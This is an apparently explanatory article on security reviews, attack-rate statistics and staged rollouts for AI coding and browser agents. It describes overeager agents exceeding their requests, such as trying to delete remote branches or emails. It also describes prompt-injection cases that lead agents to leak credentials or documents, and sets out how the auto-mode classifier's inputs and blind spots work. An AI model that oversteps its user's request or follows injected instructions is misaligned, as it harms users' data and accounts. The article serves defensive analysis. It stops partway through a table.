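# Security reviews, published threat models and staged rollouts before the public release of AI developer tools

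## What a release gate and a published security model are

An agentic developer tool is an AI product that carries out software tasks by itself, such as editing files, running commands and browsing the web. Earlier coding assistants only suggested text. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub's Copilot coding agent and Cursor. Such a tool usually has the same access as the person who started it, so a mistake or a successful attack can damage real files and accounts. Its maker has to decide how much security work to finish before public release, and how much of that work to publish. A release gate is a condition that a product, or a riskier setting of it, must meet before it goes to more users. A security model is the vendor's account of how the product should stay safe. It covers what the product protects, which controls it relies on, and what it leaves to the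 user.

### One bug fix, and what the agent can reach

Suppose a developer at a small online shop asks a coding agent to find out why the checkout page rejects valid discount codes and to fix the problem. The agent opens the repository, the folder that holds the shop's source code and its history. It reads a customer's bug report, the project's README file and a file of rules for coding assistants. It runs the tests from the command line and traces the fault to an outside library. Then it opens the library's documentation on the web, installs a newer version, edits two files and runs the tests again.

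All that time the agent could reach far more than two files. It had the whole source code and a network connection through which it could send out anything it read. It probably also had the passwords and access keys that developers keep on their machines for cloud services. *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* (Lazzaro, 2025) quotes John Cranney, head of engineering at the training company Secure Code Warrior, who says that these tools "work within the privilege level of the developer executing them".

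Strangers wrote much of what the agent read. A customer wrote the bug report, volunteers wrote the documentation, and the house rules may have come from a public collection. Any of these people could have added a sentence aimed at the agent. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists other entry points for an attack, including filenames, project templates and any service the tool reaches through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

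This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Instructions hidden in content an AI reads, such as a web page or code file, lead it to act against its user's wishes. In the shop, a line in the library's documentation might lead the agent to send the access keys to an outsider while it fixes the discount codes. The developer would still see a working checkout page. Liu and colleagues planted 314 such attacks in coding rule files, gave Cursor and GitHub Copilot ordinary tasks in five codebases, and recorded the commands the tools ran. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. Those were 2025 versions of both products, so the figures are poor evidence about current ones. Liu and colleagues also found, in a result that should stay relevant longer, that cutting off the agent's access to the command line did not end the problem, because the agent could still write hostile code into a file that the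 developer would run later.

### Why no vendor claims to have solved it

A language model receives the developer's request, the README and the web page as one continuous stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the resulting weakness with SQL injection, an older flaw in which text that an attacker types into a web form reaches a database and runs there as a command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by marking in advance which part of a query is data, so that the database engine never runs that part as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate data from commands, since it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant with privileges that a less privileged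 outsider can trick it into using. Training and filters can make the trick harder, but David C expects that they may never eliminate it, and advises that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad place for a language model.

The vendors say much the same. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that protection inside the model "will never be 100% effective". Test results support this. In a public contest that NIST, the US standards institute, helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

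### Controls around the model

Vendors therefore put controls around the model as well. The simplest is the permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. At launch, Claude Code could read freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic reasoned that its users were developers, who can read a command and judge it. Within weeks users were tiring of the prompts, and they approved about 93% of them, according to the company's usage data. Most of what a working agent does is harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. But someone who approves nearly every prompt can easily miss a harmful action, and Anthropic concluded that attention drops as the prompts pile up.

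A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code lets the agent read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network access by default. It cut permission prompts by 84%. In the shop, it would prevent the access keys from being sent out, whatever the documentation page contained. It would also block the documentation page until the developer allowed that address.

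Each address that a sandbox allows is a possible way for data to leave. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers to function. An outside report showed that hostile instructions in a file could make the agent send a user's documents to an attacker's account through this permitted connection, even though the sandbox worked as intended. Anthropic now treats allowing an address as permission to use every function available there.

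Some attacks arrive through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt that looked like routine instructions. In 24 of 25 runs of that prompt, Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address. A filter that checks for departures from the user's wishes is little help against such an attack because the user typed the request, but limits on which files and network addresses Claude can access still work.

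Both kinds of control apply at trust boundaries, where material from a less trusted source meets something with more privileges. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) names four for coding agents. In the shop, they would mean that the developer's request takes priority over the README, the agent treats what its tools return as information and never as instructions, one connected tool cannot control another, and nothing an attacker plants in one session affects later ones.

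A check on a boundary also has to happen before anything can cross it. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let an attacker's code run before the user had consented. Each fix made Claude Code wait for the developer's answer before using the project's settings. The errors and their fixes were ordinary programming matters, and the flaws were discovered after release.

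### Attack success rate

Vendors usually express the remaining risk as an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by either the number tried or the number the model encountered. If an agent never opens the page containing an attack, that attack lowers the rate only when the vendor divides by attacks tried.

A low rate can still add up. Take a rate of 1% per encounter. The agent withstands one attack with probability 0.99 and withstands n independent attacks with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one success is

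1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

If each encounter with a real attack has a 1% chance of ending in a successful attack, the chance of at least one success is about 10% over 10 encounters, about 63% over 100, and more than 99% over 500. To keep the chance over 100 encounters down to 1%, a vendor would need a rate of about 0.01% per encounter. A developer who works only on private code may go a year without encountering an attack, while a product with millions of users can expect to encounter them regularly.

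The formula assumes that encounters are independent, and real ones often aren't. Test results for Claude Opus 5 show this. Anthropic published them in its September 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1. (A system card is a document that a vendor publishes with a model or product to report its safety tests and known risks.) The security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without the filters that Anthropic adds to catch injected text, 2.68% of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have had a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in any given scenario, and would have succeeded in practically all 40. It succeeded in only 27, about eight times each on average, and failed all 200 attempts in each of the other 13. A vendor could truthfully report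 the attack success rate as 2.68% of attempts or 68% of scenarios. NIST drew a related conclusion from its own experiments on agent hijacking, that testing over repeated attempts may give more realistic results.

The attack success rate also depends on the attacker. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. Against the same model, 90.93% of attempts succeeded, or 18.21% with the filters on. In both cases, at least one attempt succeeded in every scenario. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios. That is a fair point, since few real attackers can rehearse against their target. Still, 2.68% and 90.93% are both correct attack success rates for the same model on the same tasks.

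That is a reason to read headlines with care. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was based on a real result. With safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, and none succeeded in a new set of 110 in September. The result doesn't carry over to coding. Anthropic also warned, in the July 2026 card that reported the first result, that fixed collections of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

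Comparing vendors is harder still. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports a single robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model (higher is better). If the score is one minus the attack success rate, as the article implies, that rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

### Review, publication and limited access

Software companies had routine security practices before agents existed. In a design review, engineers look for weaknesses in a plan before it is built. In threat modelling, they write down what they are protecting, from whom, by what means, and which attacks they will not defend against. Published threat models differ widely in how much of this they spell out. Hired outsiders then attack the nearly finished product, and a bug bounty pays anyone who reports a flaw, usually after release. Much of this carries over to agents. Anthropic describes its security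 work before the launch of code execution in its chat product, claude.ai, as mostly traditional, such as network configuration and logins between internal services. Its reviewers concentrated on the parts Anthropic had built itself, because those had been least exposed to serious attackers. They were right to do so, since a component built in-house was later the weak point in the Cowork leak.

The usual way of fixing security flaws carries over badly to prompt injection. A reviewer can confirm that Claude Code no longer runs a project's settings too early, but for prompt injection can only report that the rate of successful attacks has fallen. Someone then has to decide what rate is low enough to give more people access.

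Before release, a vendor can review the product internally, publish a security model, and limit who gets it, and it can do any of these without the others. GitHub told Lazzaro in December 2025 that it follows "a strict threat model" when it develops agentic features, and it listed several of its rules. Customers learn from this that a review takes place, but they have to trust that it is good. Internal checks sometimes fail. Earlier that year, an intruder planted a prompt in Amazon's Q coding assistant to wipe users' files, and the altered version passed Amazon's verification and stayed publicly available for two days. Amazon said that the incident affected no customer resources.

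A developer can publish a security model without a security review or a limit on access. An open-source project can post a page on its model the day it offers the program to everyone, before any outside tester has examined the program. Publication can also follow release. Anthropic's essay on containment, which is unusually frank about what went wrong, appeared after all three products it covers had reached customers. A document published that late can help people decide how to use a tool, but it can't delay the tool's release.

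A vendor can also restrict access without publishing anything, by inviting a thousand users and letting them find the faults. In a staged rollout, the product goes to a small group first and then to larger groups as evidence accumulates. If the groups grow on a fixed schedule regardless of the evidence, the rollout only determines who gets access first. Outside testing can also come after release. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it was still setting up the live bug bounty whose results had appeared in earlier system cards.

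Restricted access may also serve a different purpose. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations with a legitimate need in those fields can apply for Mythos. This arrangement protects other people from users who might misuse the model, but a developer whose agent has opened a hostile web page needs a different kind of protection.

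### What the release labels mean

Vendors label the stages of a release. A research preview is usually an early version released to learn from its use. A public beta is open to anyone who accepts that it is unfinished, and general availability means the vendor offers the product as ready for ordinary customers. No common standard sets the security tests a product must pass for each label. Google kept the beta label on Gmail from 2004 to 2009, while millions of people used it for their everyday mail.

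The label "preview" doesn't indicate who can get a product. Google released its coding tool Antigravity to the general public as a preview. Anthropic used the same label for Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose potential for damage it judged too high to ship in April 2026. VentureBeat described it as a model that "nobody can buy yet". Access can also change after a general release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a model safe for general use, later suspended all access, and then restored it.

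## Claude in Chrome and the attack rates published at each release stage

Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model read pages, click links and fill in forms in Google's Chrome browser. It can use any account the user has logged in to. It is a browser agent, not a coding tool, though developers have been able to pair it with Claude Code to test web pages since December 2025. It is relevant to developer tools because Anthropic published prompt injection results at each of three release stages: a pilot in August 2025, a beta that November, and general availability in August 2026. VentureBeat described prompt injection as a risk that no one had quantified for years, so three sets of figures for one product are unusual, but they are easy to misread.

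### A pilot with 1,000 users

On 26 August 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to 1,000 subscribers to Max, a plan that cost $100 or $200 a month (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome*, 2025). Anthropic's announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, reported results from 123 test cases in 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In one attack that succeeded without safeguards, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking.

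As safeguards, Anthropic had revised Claude's standing instructions, blocked financial, adult and pirate sites, and started testing classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious text or unusual requests for data. Users could also choose which sites Claude could visit, and Claude asked before it bought or published anything or shared personal data. Anthropic ran all the tests in an optional autonomous mode with fewer of these requests for approval, so the 11.2% describes a riskier setting than the default. It also doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 123. Anthropic must have run some cases more than once or left some out of the count, but it didn't specify in the announcement which it did.

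A separate test covered four types of attack specific to browser agents, such as instructions in hidden form fields or tab titles. The new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic had designed some of its defences for exactly these attacks, so the result mainly confirms that those defences worked as intended.

In a blog note also titled *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the main figure, 11.2%, "still a catastrophic failure rate". He doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the risk, though he credited Anthropic with the most open-eyed approach so far. He wanted complete protection before anyone released a product of this kind, so a fall from 11% to 1% would not satisfy him. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) similarly argues that even a very small failure rate is unacceptable for agents with access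 to email or banking.

### From the waitlist to every paying subscriber

Anthropic expanded access to 10,000 users on 16 September 2025 and to the rest of the waitlist on 29 September, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*. The notes for those two dates describe new functions, such as longer tasks and work across several tabs, but contain no attack rates. The latest rate in the announcement was then still 11.2%, though Anthropic may well have had newer results internally.

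Anthropic published the second set of figures on 24 November, when the extension went into beta for all Max subscribers. It had built a new automated attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work, and makes 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic ran the attacker against four models, testing each with no safeguards, with the safeguards from the August launch, and with improved safeguards.

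| Model | No safeguards | August safeguards | November safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The attacker and the scoring were the same throughout, so these twelve numbers can be compared, and they support Anthropic's claim of progress. The November safeguards cut every model's rate by at least four fifths. The August safeguards had roughly halved the rate in the August test, but against the new attacker they lowered it by about a fifth for Sonnet 4 and by a twentieth for Opus 4.5. The pilot users had weaker protection than the August figures suggested, at least against this kind of attacker.

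Anthropic led with the 1.4% rate for Opus 4.5, its newest model. Haiku 4.5, which had become the extension's default model in October, had the highest rate of the four. Users could switch between models, so their protection depended partly on a choice they probably made for speed or quality. Anthropic also warned that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk", and presented the results as progress, not a solution. On the same day it added a feature that lets users approve a plan once and have Claude carry out the whole task within that plan without asking again. Anthropic extended the beta to all paid plans on 18 December.

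### General availability and a harder test

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced the third stage in August 2026. The extension became a regular product on every paid plan. Claude could now act without approval for each step because a classifier compared each action with the user's request, as in Claude Code's auto mode. A second layer, which Anthropic calls probes, scanned incoming web content for injected instructions.

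Anthropic reran its old test, which it said originated in the pilot. No attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even without the probes and the classifier. Anthropic retired the test because it couldn't show which model was safer. This result was to be expected, because Anthropic adds attacks that beat a current model to the library it uses to train later ones, so a test made from known techniques should get easier with every round.

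The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Without safeguards, 17.6% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With the probes and the classifier on, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful ones by hand and found them all in low-severity scenarios.

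The July 2026 system card for Opus 5 describes what looks like the same test, with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. It also reports rates without safeguards of 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 29.7% for Mythos 5, both worse than the 17.6% for the older Opus 4.5. The text of the launch announcement mentions neither result, so its comparison of Opus 4.5 with Opus 5 suggests steady improvement from one model to the next, even though the rates were much higher for these two models in between.

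The safeguards made up for that step. With auto mode on, one attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8, a reduction of about 400 times. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique on LessWrong, had questioned whether safeguards close the gap left by a less robust model, since they are a patch applied at deployment. They did on this test, but the concern still applies to attacks that the safeguards fail to recognise, because almost a third of attempts succeeded without them.

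A filter against misuse in cybersecurity made some users easier to attack. When it is triggered, Fable 5 hands the session to an older model, Opus 4.8, without the user choosing it. In a further version of the browser test, published in September 2026 with 110 new scenarios, Anthropic recorded one successful attack with auto mode on, and it came after such a handover from Fable 5. With safeguards off, 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Opus 4.8 was answering in 20 of those 29, although it handled only 11% of all attempts. Attacks succeeded in roughly 17% of the attempts handed to Opus 4.8 and less than 1% of those Fable 5.1 handled itself.

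If all 1,290 attempts in the July test were independent, zero successes would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 0.23%. But the test made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario are unlikely to be independent. Counted by scenario, the share of similar scenarios in which an attacker would succeed at least once could be as high as 2.3%. In the September version, red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied the same attacks to newer models. A determined attacker would work against the current model with its current safeguards, and these browser results don't measure how often that would succeed.

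### One model, three very different rates

The headline attack rates of 11.2%, 1.4% and 0.3% come from different attacks on different models, so they do not show that the product became almost forty times safer in a year. Anthropic has put only one configuration, Opus 4.5 with the November 2025 safeguards, through several of its tests.

| Date of result | Attacks | How success was judged | Rate for Opus 4.5 with November 2025 safeguards |
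|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | By a small model, Haiku 4.5 | 1.4% |
| February 2026 | Automated attacker, 389 scenarios, 10 attempts each | By a program in each scenario | 0.21% |
| August 2026 | Professional red-teamers | By a newer grading system with manual review | 16.7% |

The measured rate fell to a seventh of its earlier level and then rose about eightyfold, although the protection stayed roughly the same. Stronger attacks probably account for most of the rise. The probes that had cut the rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% in November 2025 cut it only from 17.6% to 16.7% against the red-teamers. Anthropic's February results had hinted at this. In those results, 0.29% of browser attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 without safeguards, but 17.8% succeeded in a test of general computer use with a stronger attacker supplied by Gray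 Swan.

The grader also changed. In November 2025, Anthropic noted that its grader, Haiku 4.5, missed almost no successful attacks but might count some failed ones as successes, which would raise the reported rate. By August 2026 that grader was no longer available, and its replacement made fewer such mistakes, so some of the apparent progress on the old test could come from more accurate grading. Anthropic also ran the November test without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts, and the August 2026 test with it. This setting can change the results considerably. In the July card, attacks on Opus 4.8 without safeguards succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with thinking and 17.8% without thinking.

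The published attack rates also use different denominators. In the pilot announcement, Anthropic divided by test cases. In November 2025 it divided by the attacks that reached each model. For the July 2026 card, it chose scenarios in which the attack always reaches the model, and divided by attempts. In the launch announcement a month later, it went back to dividing by attacks that reached the model. It also disclosed that fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than the other models, so dividing by attempts would have made Opus 4.5 look better than it was. Dividing by attacks that reached the model was fairer there, but it makes the figures harder to compare with those in the card.

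### Releases without a numerical gate

Anthropic announced no numerical threshold in advance for any of these steps. When the pilot began, it wrote that it wanted to get the percentages "much closer to zero" before a wider release. In November it said the improvements had informed its decision to expand, and in August 2026 that its defences gave it the confidence to make the extension generally available. Even if these statements are true, outsiders cannot check whether a result met the standard, because Anthropic could decide what counted as close enough after seeing the result.

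A percentage alone would not have solved the problem. If Anthropic had promised in August 2025 to wait for a rate below 1%, Opus 4.5 with its November safeguards would have failed in November, passed in February and failed badly the following August, without becoming any more or less safe. A useful release threshold would also have to specify the attacker, the number of attempts, the denominator and the product setting. It would need a rule for replacing a test that has become too easy, because a promise tied to the old test would have given Anthropic a reason to keep it when the company was right to retire it.

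### What a pilot can find

Anthropic said it let people use an agent it knew to be vulnerable because "internal testing can't replicate the full complexity of how people browse". It argued that internal testers can't foresee every request or site, or how malicious content appears in practice, and that attackers keep inventing new methods. Pilot users would expose attacks that no one had thought to test, and Anthropic could use those attacks to train its models and classifiers.

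Whether 1,000 users are enough for that depends on how common attacks are. Nobody has published a reliable figure, so take an invented one: a hostile page turns up once in every 10,000 sessions. If each of 1,000 users has 20 sessions, the pilot covers 20,000 sessions, and the chance that at least one of them includes a hostile page is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%

The expected number of hostile pages in the pilot is only two. At the published success rate of 11.2%, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 20%. Anthropic would learn little from an attack that deceives the model, gets past the classifiers and goes unnoticed by the user, yet those are the attacks it most needs to find. If hostile pages are rarer, say one in a million sessions, the pilot's chance of meeting any falls to 2%. At that rate, a pilot with 10,000 users would have an 18% chance.

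The calculation also holds only if attackers behave as they would toward a popular product. They have little reason to write a hostile page for 1,000 people who may never visit it. Some attacks would reach the pilot anyway, since instructions aimed at Perplexity's browser Comet or at other agents might also work on Claude. But a pilot with few attacks is very weak evidence of what will happen once an agent has enough users to be worth attacking. Anthropic's precautions made testers even less likely to encounter attacks. It asked for testers without safety-critical or sensitive set-ups, advised them to start with trusted sites, and told them to avoid financial, legal and medical ones. These sensible instructions steered users away from many of the places where a new attack would do the most damage.

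A pilot is much better at revealing false alarms, which soon show up because harmless pages are plentiful. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its updated safeguards raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic than the previous ones. They also let through 0.40% of attack attempts on Opus 4.5, up from 0.21%. That may have been a good trade, and Anthropic could hardly have measured the drop in false alarms without real users.

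There is less published evidence about attacks. Anthropic lists real-world monitoring among the sources of its attack library, along with automated attackers and outside red-teamers, but neither of its later announcements reports how many attacks were found during the pilot or the beta, or whether any user was harmed. The attacks that exposed the weakness of Opus 4.5 came from professionals. Real traffic can clearly help, however. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting prompt injection, records when each injection was detected in production, because attacks change over time. The argument for real use is therefore plausible in general, and strongest for a product that already has many users. It is a weak justification for a pilot of 1,000 people, unless the main aim was to learn about ordinary browsing.

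### Flaws that the tests did not cover

Releasing a product also lets independent researchers examine it. *Building Browser Agents* recounts how the security team at Brave, a rival browser maker, showed that hidden text on a web page could make Comet fetch one-time passwords from a user's email. The team didn't have to wait for an attack to find this flaw. A vendor could get some of the same benefit by letting outside researchers test a product before customers use it.

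Researchers also found a kind of flaw in Claude in Chrome that Anthropic's published attack rates don't cover. In July 2026, during the beta, *Claude's AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that another extension in the same browser could push Claude into tasks involving a user's Gmail, calendar and other private data. The researchers had alerted Anthropic several times, but the flaw was still open. In September, after general availability, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described a related weakness that affected Claude in Chrome and agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

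Both attacks need a malicious extension in the user's browser, which makes them less worrying than an attack from a web page that anyone might open. The browser tests plant their attacks in the content that Claude reads, so a 0% attack rate on those tests does not rule out an unfixed flaw in the connection between two extensions. Someone who read only the launch announcement would not know that this risk existed.

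Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a help page for users, is more cautious than the announcement. In it, Anthropic warns that the risk "is not zero", that new attacks may fall outside its tests, and that users remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf. The page gives an attack rate of less than 0.08% for Opus 4.8, which matches the one success in 1,290 attempts from the July card, but omits the model's 31.5% rate without safeguards. Anthropic has loosened some of the early restrictions. It blocked financial sites during the pilot, but Claude now asks permission before opening one. Automatic approval is the default in the side panel, where most subscribers use the extension.

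The two pages also differ on what the product is for. In the launch announcement, Anthropic recommends the extension for internal dashboards, older company systems and supplier portals, which Claude can reach through the user's existing logins. On the help page, Anthropic strongly advises against using it to access work accounts with sensitive company data, which many internal dashboards contain.

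## Claude Code's auto mode and the evidence for changing a default

Auto mode is a Claude Code setting that hands the approval of actions to a second AI model. Anthropic offered it to some paying teams in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions for most subscribers in August. Claude Code was already widely used, so this release gate applied to one setting rather than the whole product. A new default affects people who never chose it, so it needs stronger evidence than an optional feature.

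### Approving everything or nothing

Before auto mode, most developers either answered Claude Code's permission prompts or switched off every check with the "dangerously-skip-permissions" flag. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* called this "an awkward choice". Developers could also use a sandbox, but Anthropic considered it high-maintenance because users have to configure each new capability.

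Manual approval protects people only if they read what they approve. Anthropic reported in March that users approved about 93% of prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic attributes such figures to a loss of attention it calls approval fatigue. As evidence, it notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task, so they evidently do read some requests. But some of the gap between the two rejection rates would exist even if everyone read everything, because a plan can be a poor design, while a command that runs the tests rarely deserves a refusal.

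Many users were already bypassing the permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupted Claude more often while it worked, so they were still supervising it, though less through the prompts.

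### What the second model sees

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains the mode's design. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project folder without review. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside that folder go to a classifier, which at launch was the model Sonnet 4.6. In the example of the online shop with the faulty discount codes, Claude's two edits would need no review, while the classifier would check the test run, the request for the documentation page and the installation of the new library version.

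The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations, so that Claude can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the contents of files and web pages, which could contain injected instructions. If a hidden instruction led Claude to send the shop's access keys to a stranger, the classifier would see a request about discount codes and an attempt to send keys to an unknown address.

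When a user says "cancel my job" and Claude picks one from a list, the classifier can't see the list, so it can't tell whether Claude picked the right job. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for better resistance to prompt injection. A separate probe scans what Claude reads and adds a warning to suspicious content, an arrangement Claude in Chrome also uses.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

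### Four reasons an agent might do harm

The threat model in the March post names four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- The agent is overeager. It understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" and Claude tried to delete branches on the remote server.
- It makes an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy.
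- Someone has hijacked it through prompt injection.
- The model is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, because it had real examples of them, and argued that blocking a harmful action works whatever the cause. That argument is reasonable when the harm is visible in the action, but weaker when the user has unknowingly typed the harmful request, as in the February phishing exercise. The threat model doesn't list this case. By August Anthropic had added a category of data leaks that the classifier should never approve, even on request. This might stop such an attack, but Anthropic published no test of it.

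Edits inside the project folder are another gap, because the agent can alter a file that the developer later runs, which is the delayed attack Liu and colleagues described. In March, Anthropic relied on developers to catch bad edits through version control, the record of changes to the code. Anthropic's current documentation page *permission modes* describes a later check for changes that would leak secrets when they run. This check happens when Claude commits or pushes the change, which may be after the developer has run the file.

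### The launch figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions and reported the results after the quick first stage and after both stages.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

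The second stage cuts wrongful blocks about twentyfold but lets through two to three times as many overeager actions. Anthropic could have left it out and released a safer but much more annoying product. It published results with and without the second stage, so outsiders can see how much safety it gave up for convenience, which vendors rarely show.

Anthropic called 17% "the honest number", but 52 cases can't establish it very precisely. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine misses. The Wilson formula, a standard way to estimate the range around a proportion, gives

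(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share (9/52), n is the number of cases (52) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. The classifier might miss one overeager action in eleven, or nearly one in three.

The formula doesn't account for uncertainty from how Anthropic collected the cases. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and decide what the classifier should see. A fresh set might well give a higher miss rate. The August announcement contains no updated figure for overeager actions.

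In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), for example, does not authorise overwriting the shared history. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test of this kind of uncertainty, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Ordinary work contains fewer such cases, so 81% is a poor estimate of everyday risk, but the result suggests that the 17% depends heavily on how clearly users say what they want.

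### From a preview to the default

On 24 March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on the Team plan and said in its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that Enterprise and API customers would follow within days. It gave no reason for starting with Team. Max subscribers got access when Opus 4.7 was released, according to dsebastien's *Claude Code Auto Mode*. *Claude Code 2.1.158* (Creeta, 2026) reports that Anthropic extended auto mode on 30 May to customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those customers had to enable it with an extra setting until 10 July, when version 2.1.207 removed that requirement (Ishikawa, 2026, *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207*). Anthropic declared auto mode generally available the same day.

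Four weeks later, Anthropic announced the new default and published its evidence. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, and Hall (2026) confirmed the switch that day in *PSA*. Enterprise customers, API users and customers of the cloud platforms still had to opt in. Anthropic said this was to give administrators time to review the change. It planned to work with its cloud partners to extend the default to these groups "in the coming month".

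That is a sensible reason, but it concerns notice, not safety. Anthropic named no result from the first group that would delay the second. Individual subscribers, who have no administrator to review anything for them, got one week. The wider change came somewhat later than planned. According to the current documentation, auto mode is the starting mode on every plan and provider from version 2.1.283, except for organisations configured for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* dates an earlier version, 2.1.277, to 18 September.

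Anthropic can switch auto mode off from its own servers, and new sessions then start with manual approval. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it, though Claude Code might show them a one-time prompt offering to change it.

In March Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who skip all permission checks, and "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. Manual approval was the default, so careful users had no need to change their settings, and the August change moved them to auto mode automatically along with careless users. It left out many of the people who had most to gain, because users whose settings skipped every check kept those settings unless they accepted the offer.

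### The experiment behind the August decision

By August, Anthropic had a clearer standard for auto mode than it ever announced for Claude in Chrome. It said it had spent several months testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". The main test was an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company, did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

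The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands both stopped, each stopped alone, and neither stopped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
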